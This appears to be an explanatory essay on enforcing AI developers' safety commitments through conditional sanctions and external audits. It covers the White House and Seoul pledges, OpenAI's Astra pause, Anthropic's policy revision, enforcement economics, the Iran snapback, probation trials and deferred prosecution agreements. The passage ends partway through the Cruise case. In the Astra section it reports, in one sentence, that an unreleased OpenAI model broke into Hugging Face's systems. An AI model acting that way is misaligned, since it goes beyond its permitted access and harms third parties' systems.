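# Conditional Sanctions and External Audits as Enforcement of AI Developers' Commitments

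## What AI developers promise, and what enforcing a promise requires

Conditional sanctions and external audits are two ways to make AI developers keep their published safety promises. A conditional sanction is a penalty that an authority fixes or threatens in advance and imposes only if the developer breaches a stated condition. In an external audit, outsiders check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. Both are much older than AI. Prosecutors suspend charges against companies that agree to reform, and accountants examine the books of companies that sell shares.

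A commitment is a developer's stated promise about its future conduct, whether or not the promise is legally binding. Four parties argue over these commitments. The developer trains an AI model and decides when to release it. The auditor examines the developer from outside, under a contract or a legal duty. The regulator is a public authority that can demand information and impose penalties. The public bears much of the harm if a safeguard fails, and mostly knows only what the developer chooses to publish.

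### The promises on record

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks and to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

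Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The White House called the list "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies meant it to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text contains no penalty. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

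Sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai as well as the American leaders, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Each company would also name thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government highlighted this pledge in its press release. The companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided that they published their reasons.

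Most safety frameworks rest on what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The primer's example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer unable to do both should not even keep the model. Part of the appeal is political, because people who think the dangerous capability is close and people who think it will never come can sign the same promise, since the sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

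Testing is harder than the formula suggests. Testers can't directly check whether a model would enable amateurs to build a weapon, so they use easier tasks as stand-ins, such as answering questions about laboratory work. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show whether it has reached it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an if-then commitment on hacking. If a model reaches the capability level that OpenAI labels Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them.

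The condition came into play on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. It also judged its own safeguards sufficient for release and reported that on 28 August it had restarted a large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI (2026) has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

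### Why a sincere promise may not hold

A developer can make a commitment sincerely and still break it. The benefits of making the promise (trust, goodwill with governments, easier hiring) start at once, while the developer won't have to act on it until later and may never have to. By the time a model crosses the threshold that triggers the commitment, the company has already enjoyed most of those benefits, and keeping the promise means delaying a product and leaving researchers idle. Economists call this time inconsistency, where a plan that seemed best in advance no longer does when it has to be carried out.

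Competition makes a promise to hold back harder to keep. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a careful developer that holds back loses customers and improves safety less than it otherwise would, because the rival's model will pose the danger anyway. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. If it does, it must publicly acknowledge the change, conclude that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

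Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first prominent set of if-then commitments, and it included a promise to pause. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0 and explained why (Anthropic, 2026). It had found the capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models alone, and that governments had moved slowly. The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but did not weaken any safeguard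 already in use.

Anthropic explicitly cited competition as part of its reasoning for the revision. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be right, but any developer under pressure would find it persuasive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as abandoning earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake to begin with.

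Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who described the old approach as tying the company to the mast. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and they controlled when he was released. A company that can rewrite its own policy can release itself from its commitments, and by July 2026 Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4.

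OpenAI's conduct over Astra is evidence on the other side, since the company slowed down without an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and "great cost and delays" to research. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the promise itself, because another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI gives that incident as a reason for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the company was changing the rules while applying them.

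### Four links between a promise and a penalty

Enforcement takes four things, and a promise goes unenforced if any one of them is missing:

- **A standard** clear enough that a developer can be in breach of it.
- **Evidence** of what the developer did.
- **A finding** of breach or compliance, by someone entitled to make it.
- **A consequence** that follows from the finding.

The Seoul deadline had only half of these. The standard was clear, since signatories had to publish a framework before the French summit. The evidence was also public. In March 2025, the month after the summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty signatories and twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight signatories had not published one. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.) But the Seoul text didn't specify who would declare a breach or what the penalty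 would be.

In the Astra case, the first problem is that the standard is unclear. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. Whether that counts as a halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards, which the framework leaves to OpenAI. The public evidence comes almost entirely from the company's own announcements. The finding is also made inside the company. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a violation is confirmed, OpenAI chooses the "appropriate and proportional corrective action". None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But the framework gives outsiders no way to pursue a suspicion that it did, although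 laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks.

An **evaluation** tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It mainly provides evidence of whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. An evaluation can show that a model is able to write working cyberattacks, but not whether the company then secured the model's weights.

**Verification** means confirming a factual claim with stronger evidence than the claimant's word. If a developer announces that it stopped a training run for two weeks, someone could verify this from the records of its computing clusters. Verification also supports the evidence link by making the evidence trustworthy.

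An **audit** is broader. The auditor gathers non-public evidence about the developer's claims and practices (possibly including evaluations and verified records) and concludes whether the developer met a given standard. An audit therefore supplies evidence, but its conclusion can serve as the finding only if a law or contract gives it standing; otherwise, it is an informed opinion. If the promise is vague, the auditor must first decide what it meant.

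### Scoring sixteen companies on the White House commitments

That last difficulty shows up in the most thorough attempt to check the 2023 commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

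The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined that September.

These figures come from the results section, where the numbers are the same in the preprint and in the version that Wang and colleagues published at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. The averages reported elsewhere in the paper are slightly inconsistent with them, but not enough to change the overall findings. The two abstracts give the overall average as 53% and 54%, while the sixteen individual scores in the text average 52.5%. For the security of model weights, the abstracts give an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the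 company scores, since eleven companies got zero and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got as many as two points out of three.

The scores measure disclosed conduct, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish much about what they did. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero on security, and it might have good reasons not to disclose. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Scores also vary partly because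 some commitments fit some companies poorly. Several signatories do little model development and so have few model weights to protect.

Two of the researchers independently judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they disagreed on 117 of them, nearly a quarter. They traced much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, so the researchers had to invent a test that required a company to identify such a team and show that it had either adequate resources or the authority to act. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree this often about whether a company kept its promises, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

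Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. Both changes would strengthen the standard for judging compliance and the evidence available. Enforcement would still require someone with the authority to decide whether a company had complied, and a reason for the company to care about the decision.

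## How a penalty held in reserve secures compliance

A conditional sanction gives a company a reason to care whether anyone finds it in breach. If the threat works, the authority never has to carry it out. Whether the threat works depends on the size of the penalty and the company's chances of getting away with the breach.

### The compliance condition

Call the company's gain from breaking a commitment g. It might be the money saved on a safeguard, or the revenue from releasing a model three months early. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone finds the breach and can show it. The imposition probability, q, is the chance that the authority then imposes the penalty, S. Multiplying p, q and S gives the company's expected loss from breaching, and a company that cares only about money complies if

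g < p × q × S

In *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020) write that the economics of law enforcement usually starts from the idea that a greater expected sanction brings greater compliance.

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion, and the law sets the penalty for a breach at 3% of turnover, or $900 million. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the chance that a breach ends in a penalty is 0.3, and the expected loss is $270 million. If breaching would gain the company $200 million, it complies.

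The fine is large, but it deters a breach only narrowly. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, perhaps because the company withholds some records, the expected loss drops to $180 million and a breach becomes profitable. The company will comply only if a breach has at least a 22% chance of ending in the full fine.

Now suppose the law caps the penalty at $1 million. The company would breach even if punishment were certain, because it would pay $1 million and keep $199 million. A cap of that size can deter a company from skipping a report that costs little to write, but it can't make a company delay an important product. Current AI laws contain both kinds of limit, a share of turnover and a fixed sum.

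### Reusing the same threat

A regulator with the staff for one big case can still hold several companies to their promises, because it doesn't have to prosecute the ones that comply. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect*, explain this by comparing threats with rewards. An authority that offers a reward has to pay it every time someone complies. When a threat succeeds, the authority doesn't have to carry out the penalty, so it can threaten the same person again or someone else. In one of their examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a painting worth $100 unless its owner pays $90. The owner pays, then pays again when the criminal returns the next day, spending $180 in total to protect something worth $100.

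Their most extreme example is a dictator who rules six billion people with a single bullet. Each person values their life at 1,000 and obeys an order that makes them worse off by 999, because anyone who disobeys alone will be shot.

An enforcer can make everyone comply with a single penalty by checking people in a known order and punishing the first violator. The first person complies because the penalty would be worse than complying. The second person can predict this, and so knows that the penalty will still be available for anyone further down the list. That person complies too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after them. By contrast, an authority using rewards would need one for each person.

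The effect depends on developers deciding separately. Suppose five developers would each gain $200 million from a breach, and the regulator can fine only one of them $900 million, but is certain to succeed. If four comply, the fifth would be fined $900 million for breaching, so it complies as well. But if all five breach and the regulator picks one at random, each has a one-in-five chance of being fined. Its expected loss is $180 million, less than the $200 million gain, so no company would benefit from returning to compliance on its own. The same fine could therefore leave all five complying or all five in breach.

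Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain riots in the same way. Police watching a quiet crowd are very likely to arrest the first person who throws a stone, but once a riot has started, almost everyone in it is safe from arrest. A regulator can guard against mass breach by announcing whom it will pursue first, for example the largest developer. That company can no longer count on other companies' breaches to protect it, and once it complies, the next largest becomes the first target.

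Frontier AI looks vulnerable to this problem. There are few leading developers, they watch each other closely, and they all face competitive pressure at the same time. A safety framework like OpenAI's also lets a developer weaken its safeguards after a rival has released a comparable system without them, so one developer's lapse can weaken another's commitment.

### Closer inspection for companies with a record

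Caps on fines are common outside AI. Many American states cap penalties for breaking environmental rules, for instance at $5,000 a day. Companies still comply more often than such fines would suggest. *Regulatory dealing*, a paper on the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how companies comply much of the time even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance.

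The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, which *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests. In his model, the regulator sorts companies into a lenient group, with rare inspections and light fines, and a strict group, with frequent inspections and heavy fines. A company caught in a violation in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a company in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

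Cason and Gangadharan's numbers illustrate how this gets more compliance out of a limited fine. In the strict group, a breach costs 150 on average (a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300), while complying costs 200, so a company that considered only the current round would breach. But a company that complies has a 45% chance each round of returning to the lenient group (a 50% chance of inspection, then a 90% chance of release), where a breach costs only 10 on average (a 20% chance of a fine of 50).

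If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, a company in the strict group that never complies can expect to pay 1,500 in total. One that complies in the strict group and breaches in the lenient group can expect to pay about 877. The company therefore complies in the strict group even though the expected fine in any one round is smaller than the cost of complying. Economists call this effect leverage, and it depends on the prospect of release. If the chance of release after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying only in the strict group costs about 1,737, and the company does better by never complying.

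In this model, companies with low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. The weakness is that companies in between breach while they are in the lenient group and reform only after the regulator catches them. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make these choices for real money. With the numbers above, the students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, where the theory predicts 0% and 100%. Leverage may be adequate for a pollutant that does its damage gradually, but it offers little protection where the first breach could be disastrous, as with the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

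Harrington also assumed that companies are alike and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold without those assumptions. An AI regulator is unlikely to know how much a delay costs a developer, and the cost will differ between developers.

Auditing past conduct can help deter a first breach. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax audit experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) in which compliance was higher when a failed audit led the auditor to reopen earlier years than when it led only to audits of later years. With only later years at risk, people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly until the scrutiny ended. Reopening earlier years works only if the old records still exist, and pollution regulators often can't reconstruct past emissions. If required to, AI developers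 could keep logs of past training runs and tests.

### The enforcement pyramid

Raising the fine may not meet the compliance condition, because q may fall as S rises. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences, and the threat is not credible for anything else. They point to the same effect in criminal law, where juries refuse to convict if they think a mandatory sentence is excessive.

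Suppose, in the invented example, that the law doubles the fine to $1.8 billion and the regulator becomes so reluctant to impose it that q falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected loss then falls from $270 million to $216 million, so the harsher law deters less. An AI regulator could easily end up in this position if its main penalty were an order to withdraw a model that thousands of other businesses had built into their products.

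Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of increasingly severe penalties. In their example, the regulator starts at the base with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes a civil fine, brings a criminal prosecution, suspends the licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator goes up a step when the company refuses to cooperate and relents when the company reforms. Because each step is only a little worse than the one before, the regulator can credibly threaten to take the next one.

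Increasing inspections and penalties the longer a company delays also removes its financial incentive to stall. If the penalty stays the same however long the talks last, the company can save money by negotiating instead of complying.

A regulator that holds a penalty in reserve starts with persuasion because companies have mixed motives. Some comply only when it is profitable, but most comply most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may care about profit one month and responsibility the next. Always punishing first would lose the goodwill of responsible companies and spend the regulator's budget in court, while never punishing would invite the rest to exploit it. The compliance condition is therefore a test for the hard case, a company whose only reason to comply is the penalty.

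A regulator's most severe penalties matter even if it never uses them. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station. A lawyer for a consumer group called the tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* tentatively suggests that these powers are what made gentle methods work. It is tentative because the data did not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals, so an agency that never uses its powers may have an obedient industry or may just be timid.

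The pyramid suits regulators who deal with the same companies repeatedly. In a one-off encounter, a company that cares only about money will take advantage of a regulator who starts with persuasion. An AI regulator would deal repeatedly with a handful of developers, so the pyramid may suit it. But some decisions happen only once. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and a warning letter afterwards wouldn't undo the release.

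### Deadlines, mistakes and companies that stay out

A threat with an end date weakens before it expires. If a regulator needs six months to establish a breach and its power lapses on 31 December, a company that breaches in August has little to fear. Harrington's leverage also disappears in the last round, because a company in the strict group can no longer return to the lenient one. It breaches because complying would cost 200 and the expected fine is only 150. A law or contract can reduce the problem by letting the authority punish breaches committed during the term even after the term ends.

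Wrongful findings weaken the threat in another way. A penalty deters because complying avoids it, and this is less true if compliant companies sometimes pay as well. Let r be the chance that an authority penalises a company that kept its promise. The condition becomes

g < (p × q − r) × S

With the earlier numbers and r at 0.05, breaching adds $225 million to the company's expected penalties, and the company still complies. With r at 0.1, breaching adds $180 million, and the company breaches. Errors can also make a scheme like Harrington's fail. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version with a third group for habitual offenders, which no company can leave. If inspectors never make mistakes, the third group can cut violations dramatically. If inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every company eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every round. Tests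 of dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds, so an AI regulator should expect some errors.

If the scheme is voluntary, a company can also avoid the penalty by not joining. Suppose membership is worth $230 million to a developer, perhaps through government contracts, and complying costs $200 million. With r at 0.05, an honest member also expects to lose $45 million to wrongful fines. The total cost is $245 million, so the developer stays out, although it would have complied if it had joined. Doubling the fine makes joining even less attractive, because the expected loss from wrongful fines rises to $90 million. With the original fine, cutting r to 0.02 lowers the total cost to $218 million, and the developer joins.

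A bigger fine therefore discourages honest companies as well as dishonest ones. A higher p deters cheating without this drawback, as long as the extra inspections are cheap and don't produce more false findings. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest add that a company may refuse an arrangement in which the other side can use the same threat to extract repeated concessions. Rewards carry less of this danger because the authority can't reuse a reward once it has paid it.

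A law that binds every developer removes the choice about joining, though a company can still keep a model out of that country.

### Penalties that return by default

An authority can raise q by changing what happens when there is no agreement. The best-known example is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Council would normally need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto to reimpose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked them.

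The agreement reversed this by letting a country with a veto use it to bring sanctions back. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure. A party to the agreement that believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" could take the complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If the resolution failed, through a veto or a lack of votes, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days without any further decision.

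France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was more than 40 times the agreed limit. Some of it was enriched to 60%, while the agreement allowed 3.67% and weapons need about 90%. The three countries had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, as Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025) reported.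 The sanctions returned on 28 September.

The default worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China objected but could not stop it. It was much less effective at securing compliance. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, which meant six years of open breach despite the threat. Someone still had to choose to start the mechanism, and the three European governments opened the dispute process in January 2020 and then suspended it. Carrying out the threat would have ended what was left of the agreement, and by 2025 Iranian officials were warning that Iran might also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As with the television licence, the enforcers held back for years because using the penalty would have done them so much harm.

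Iran also had less to gain from complying after 2018, when the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions, and it began to reduce its compliance in response. In terms of the compliance condition, r had risen sharply because Iran was being penalized whether or not it complied.

The European governments had to use the snapback power by the end of the summer of 2025 or lose the threat altogether, because the power was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would chair the Council that month. By then inspectors had lost access to the nuclear sites, after Israeli and American strikes in June. Iran agreed to new inspection terms in early September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran moved to suspend those terms when the sanctions returned. Carrying out the threat had therefore reduced the enforcers' remaining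 chance to see what Iran was doing.

A default can put a penalty into law over a minority's objections, but people still have to carry it out. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran maintain that the whole Iran matter lapsed in October 2025, while the European governments maintain that every earlier sanction is back in force. The committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

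A regulator could use the same device on a smaller scale by making a developer's permission to sell a model lapse each year unless an auditor confirms that the safeguards are in place. Delaying the audit would then hurt the developer, so it would want the auditor to have the evidence. Unlike the Security Council, a national regulator is subject to courts that can settle whether the permission has lapsed.

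### Evidence from suspended punishment

Probation is a conditional sanction for individuals. A judge holds back a prison sentence while the offender obeys conditions, such as staying off drugs and keeping appointments. Enough people are on probation for researchers to study it with randomised trials.

In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, thought that the threat of prison was failing because officials ignored most violations but occasionally punished one with years in prison. His programme, HOPE, began with a hearing at which the judge told offenders exactly what would happen if they broke the rules. They had to phone a hotline every weekday to find out whether they had a drug test. Anyone who failed a test was taken into custody immediately, saw a judge two days later and typically spent a few days in jail, with the long prison sentence still held in reserve.

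In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) randomly assigned 493 people in Honolulu, 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. After a year, the HOPE group had failed an average of 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the others. The HOPE group were also less than half as likely to be arrested again, and courts had sentenced them to an average of 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267. Hawken and Kleiman counted everyone assigned to HOPE, including the 22 people who never came to the first hearing, so leaving out the least cooperative people doesn't explain the result.

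Judges set different jail terms, and longer terms did not lead to fewer violations. This doesn't fit the compliance condition well, because in that formula doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. For these offenders, the certainty of punishment seems to have mattered, but not its severity within the range the judges used.

Dozens of similar programmes followed, and the US Justice Department paid for a larger trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) summarises the results for 1,504 people, 743 of them assigned to HOPE.

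| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four sites, HOPE | Four sites, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Missed appointments | 9% of appointments | 23% of appointments | 30% of people missed one | 44% of people missed one |

The four-site trial found no statistically significant differences in arrests, revocations or new convictions (28% had a new conviction with HOPE, 26% without). More people in the HOPE group broke a rule, 89% against 82%, though that may only mean that closer monitoring caught more of them. *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, by Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues, found that the programme also cost the justice system more than ordinary probation. *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* discusses a separate trial with 400 high-risk offenders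 in Delaware, which also found little difference.

Poor execution is only a partial explanation. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database that rates such programmes, reports that every site met a basic standard on at least nine of eleven features of the model, though some did not concentrate on higher-risk offenders or bring violators to court quickly. The researchers warned that the value of HOPE depends on how a place already runs its probation. Even so, the later trial should count for more than the one in Honolulu because it was three times as large and covered four different court systems.

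In the four sites, people on HOPE missed fewer appointments, were more likely to pay their fees and, in a small subsample, were less likely to fail a drug test. Officials checked this conduct directly and punished lapses at once. New crime, which the programme was meant to reduce indirectly, hardly changed. A threat may secure the specific conduct it covers and little else. A developer facing a fine for failing to publish a safety framework will probably publish one, but won't necessarily run its models more safely.

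### From probationers to companies

Hawken and Kleiman argued that HOPE succeeded because crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond more to a near-certain few days in jail than to a remote chance of a long sentence. A large AI company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate the cost of a fine that may come in three years, so speed should matter less than it did in Honolulu and the size of the penalty should matter more. HOPE's success in Hawaii and the disappointing results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of how far a $900 million fine would deter a developer.

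People still make a company's decisions, though, and the fine may not fall on them. An executive who releases a model early can collect a bonus and leave before the shareholders pay the penalty. The threat is as remote for that executive as prison was for the offenders in Honolulu. Other employees may welcome the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety managers who quietly directed inspectors to hazards that head office had refused to fix, because the company would spend the money if an inspector insisted. Penalties can work partly by strengthening the position of employees who already wanted to comply.

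Companies can also fight back in ways that people on probation can't, by appealing for years, lobbying to change the law and organising their industry against the regulator. For a company, q therefore depends partly on how much the company is willing to spend to reduce it.

The little direct evidence on companies comes from environmental regulation. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study by Helland of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected known violators more often for the next three to six months, much as Harrington's model assumes. Eckert's 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. In both studies, nobody knows how the uninspected sites behaved. These modest results are a better guide to AI developers than the probation trials, but even they may be optimistic, because an inspector can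 check a storage tank against a fixed rule, while many AI commitments leave room to argue about what counts as a breach. There are too few frontier developers to run a randomised trial on them.

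## Deferred prosecution agreements

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company and leave it pending while the company meets terms that both sides have signed. They drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms for a few years, and can take it to court if the company doesn't.

A DPA requires an underlying crime, and breaking a voluntary safety commitment is not in itself a crime. Boeing and the self-driving car company Cruise each signed a DPA after deceiving a federal agency, which is a crime.

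### From charge to dismissal

The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, signed in January 2021, shows the usual order of events. Prosecutors filed one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing gave up its rights to a grand jury and a speedy trial, and signed a statement of facts describing how two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion to its airline customers, and $500 million to the families of people killed in two crashes.

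For the next three years, Boeing also had to run a compliance programme able to prevent and detect fraud, tell prosecutors promptly about any new evidence of fraud against a regulator or customer, and provide the documents and witnesses they asked for. It had to report on its progress at least every three months. Many DPAs also require a monitor, an outsider who works inside the company and reports on its compliance, but Boeing's did not.

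At the end of the term, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that the company had made all required disclosures, and a false certification would have been a separate crime. Prosecutors would then wait six months before asking the court to dismiss the charge for good. During those months they could still act on a breach from the last days of the term, so the threat of prosecution did not weaken as the term neared its end. Boeing also agreed to suspend the statute of limitations for the term plus a year.

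### A confession signed in advance

The threat of prosecution is credible mainly because of the company's admission. To prove corporate fraud, prosecutors normally have to show a jury what particular employees knew years earlier, against a company that can afford to contest every document. Boeing agreed that if the deferred prosecution went ahead, it would not dispute the statement of facts or argue that the rules of evidence made it inadmissible. The statement also recorded that the facts in it proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. If a Boeing spokesperson publicly contradicted the statement, the company had five business days to repudiate the remark or be in breach of the agreement.

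A company that breaches a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) faces trial for the original crime. Neglecting a compliance programme is not an offence, but under a DPA it can expose the company to conviction for a fraud it has already admitted. Prosecutors can therefore attach a criminal penalty to almost any duty the company will sign, including duties that no law imposes.

American prosecutors also decide whether a company has breached its agreement. Boeing's agreement left that decision to their "sole discretion". They had to give written notice, wait 30 days for the company's explanation and consider it, but they did not have to convince a judge. Courts have similarly little say in approving a DPA. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling in the Boeing case, repeats the court's earlier view that trial judges cannot review the substance of a DPA.

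In the United Kingdom, which introduced DPAs by a 2013 law, a judge decides whether to approve an agreement and whether the company has breached it. Prosecutors must persuade the judge that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge announces the approval, with reasons, in open court. If prosecutors later suspect a breach, the judge decides whether the company more likely than not failed to comply. If so, the judge can end the agreement or invite the two sides to agree on a remedy.

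The British system protects a company better against a wrongful finding, and the public learns why the company escaped trial. But the threat of prosecution takes longer to carry out, because prosecutors have to prove the breach. The risk to an American company depends more on how willing the prosecutor is to act.

### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, signed a DPA in November 2024 over what it had told a regulator about one of its driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

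According to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on a video call the following morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems prevented that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that was supposed to cover events after the crash but omitted the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the video the same day but did not correct its account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

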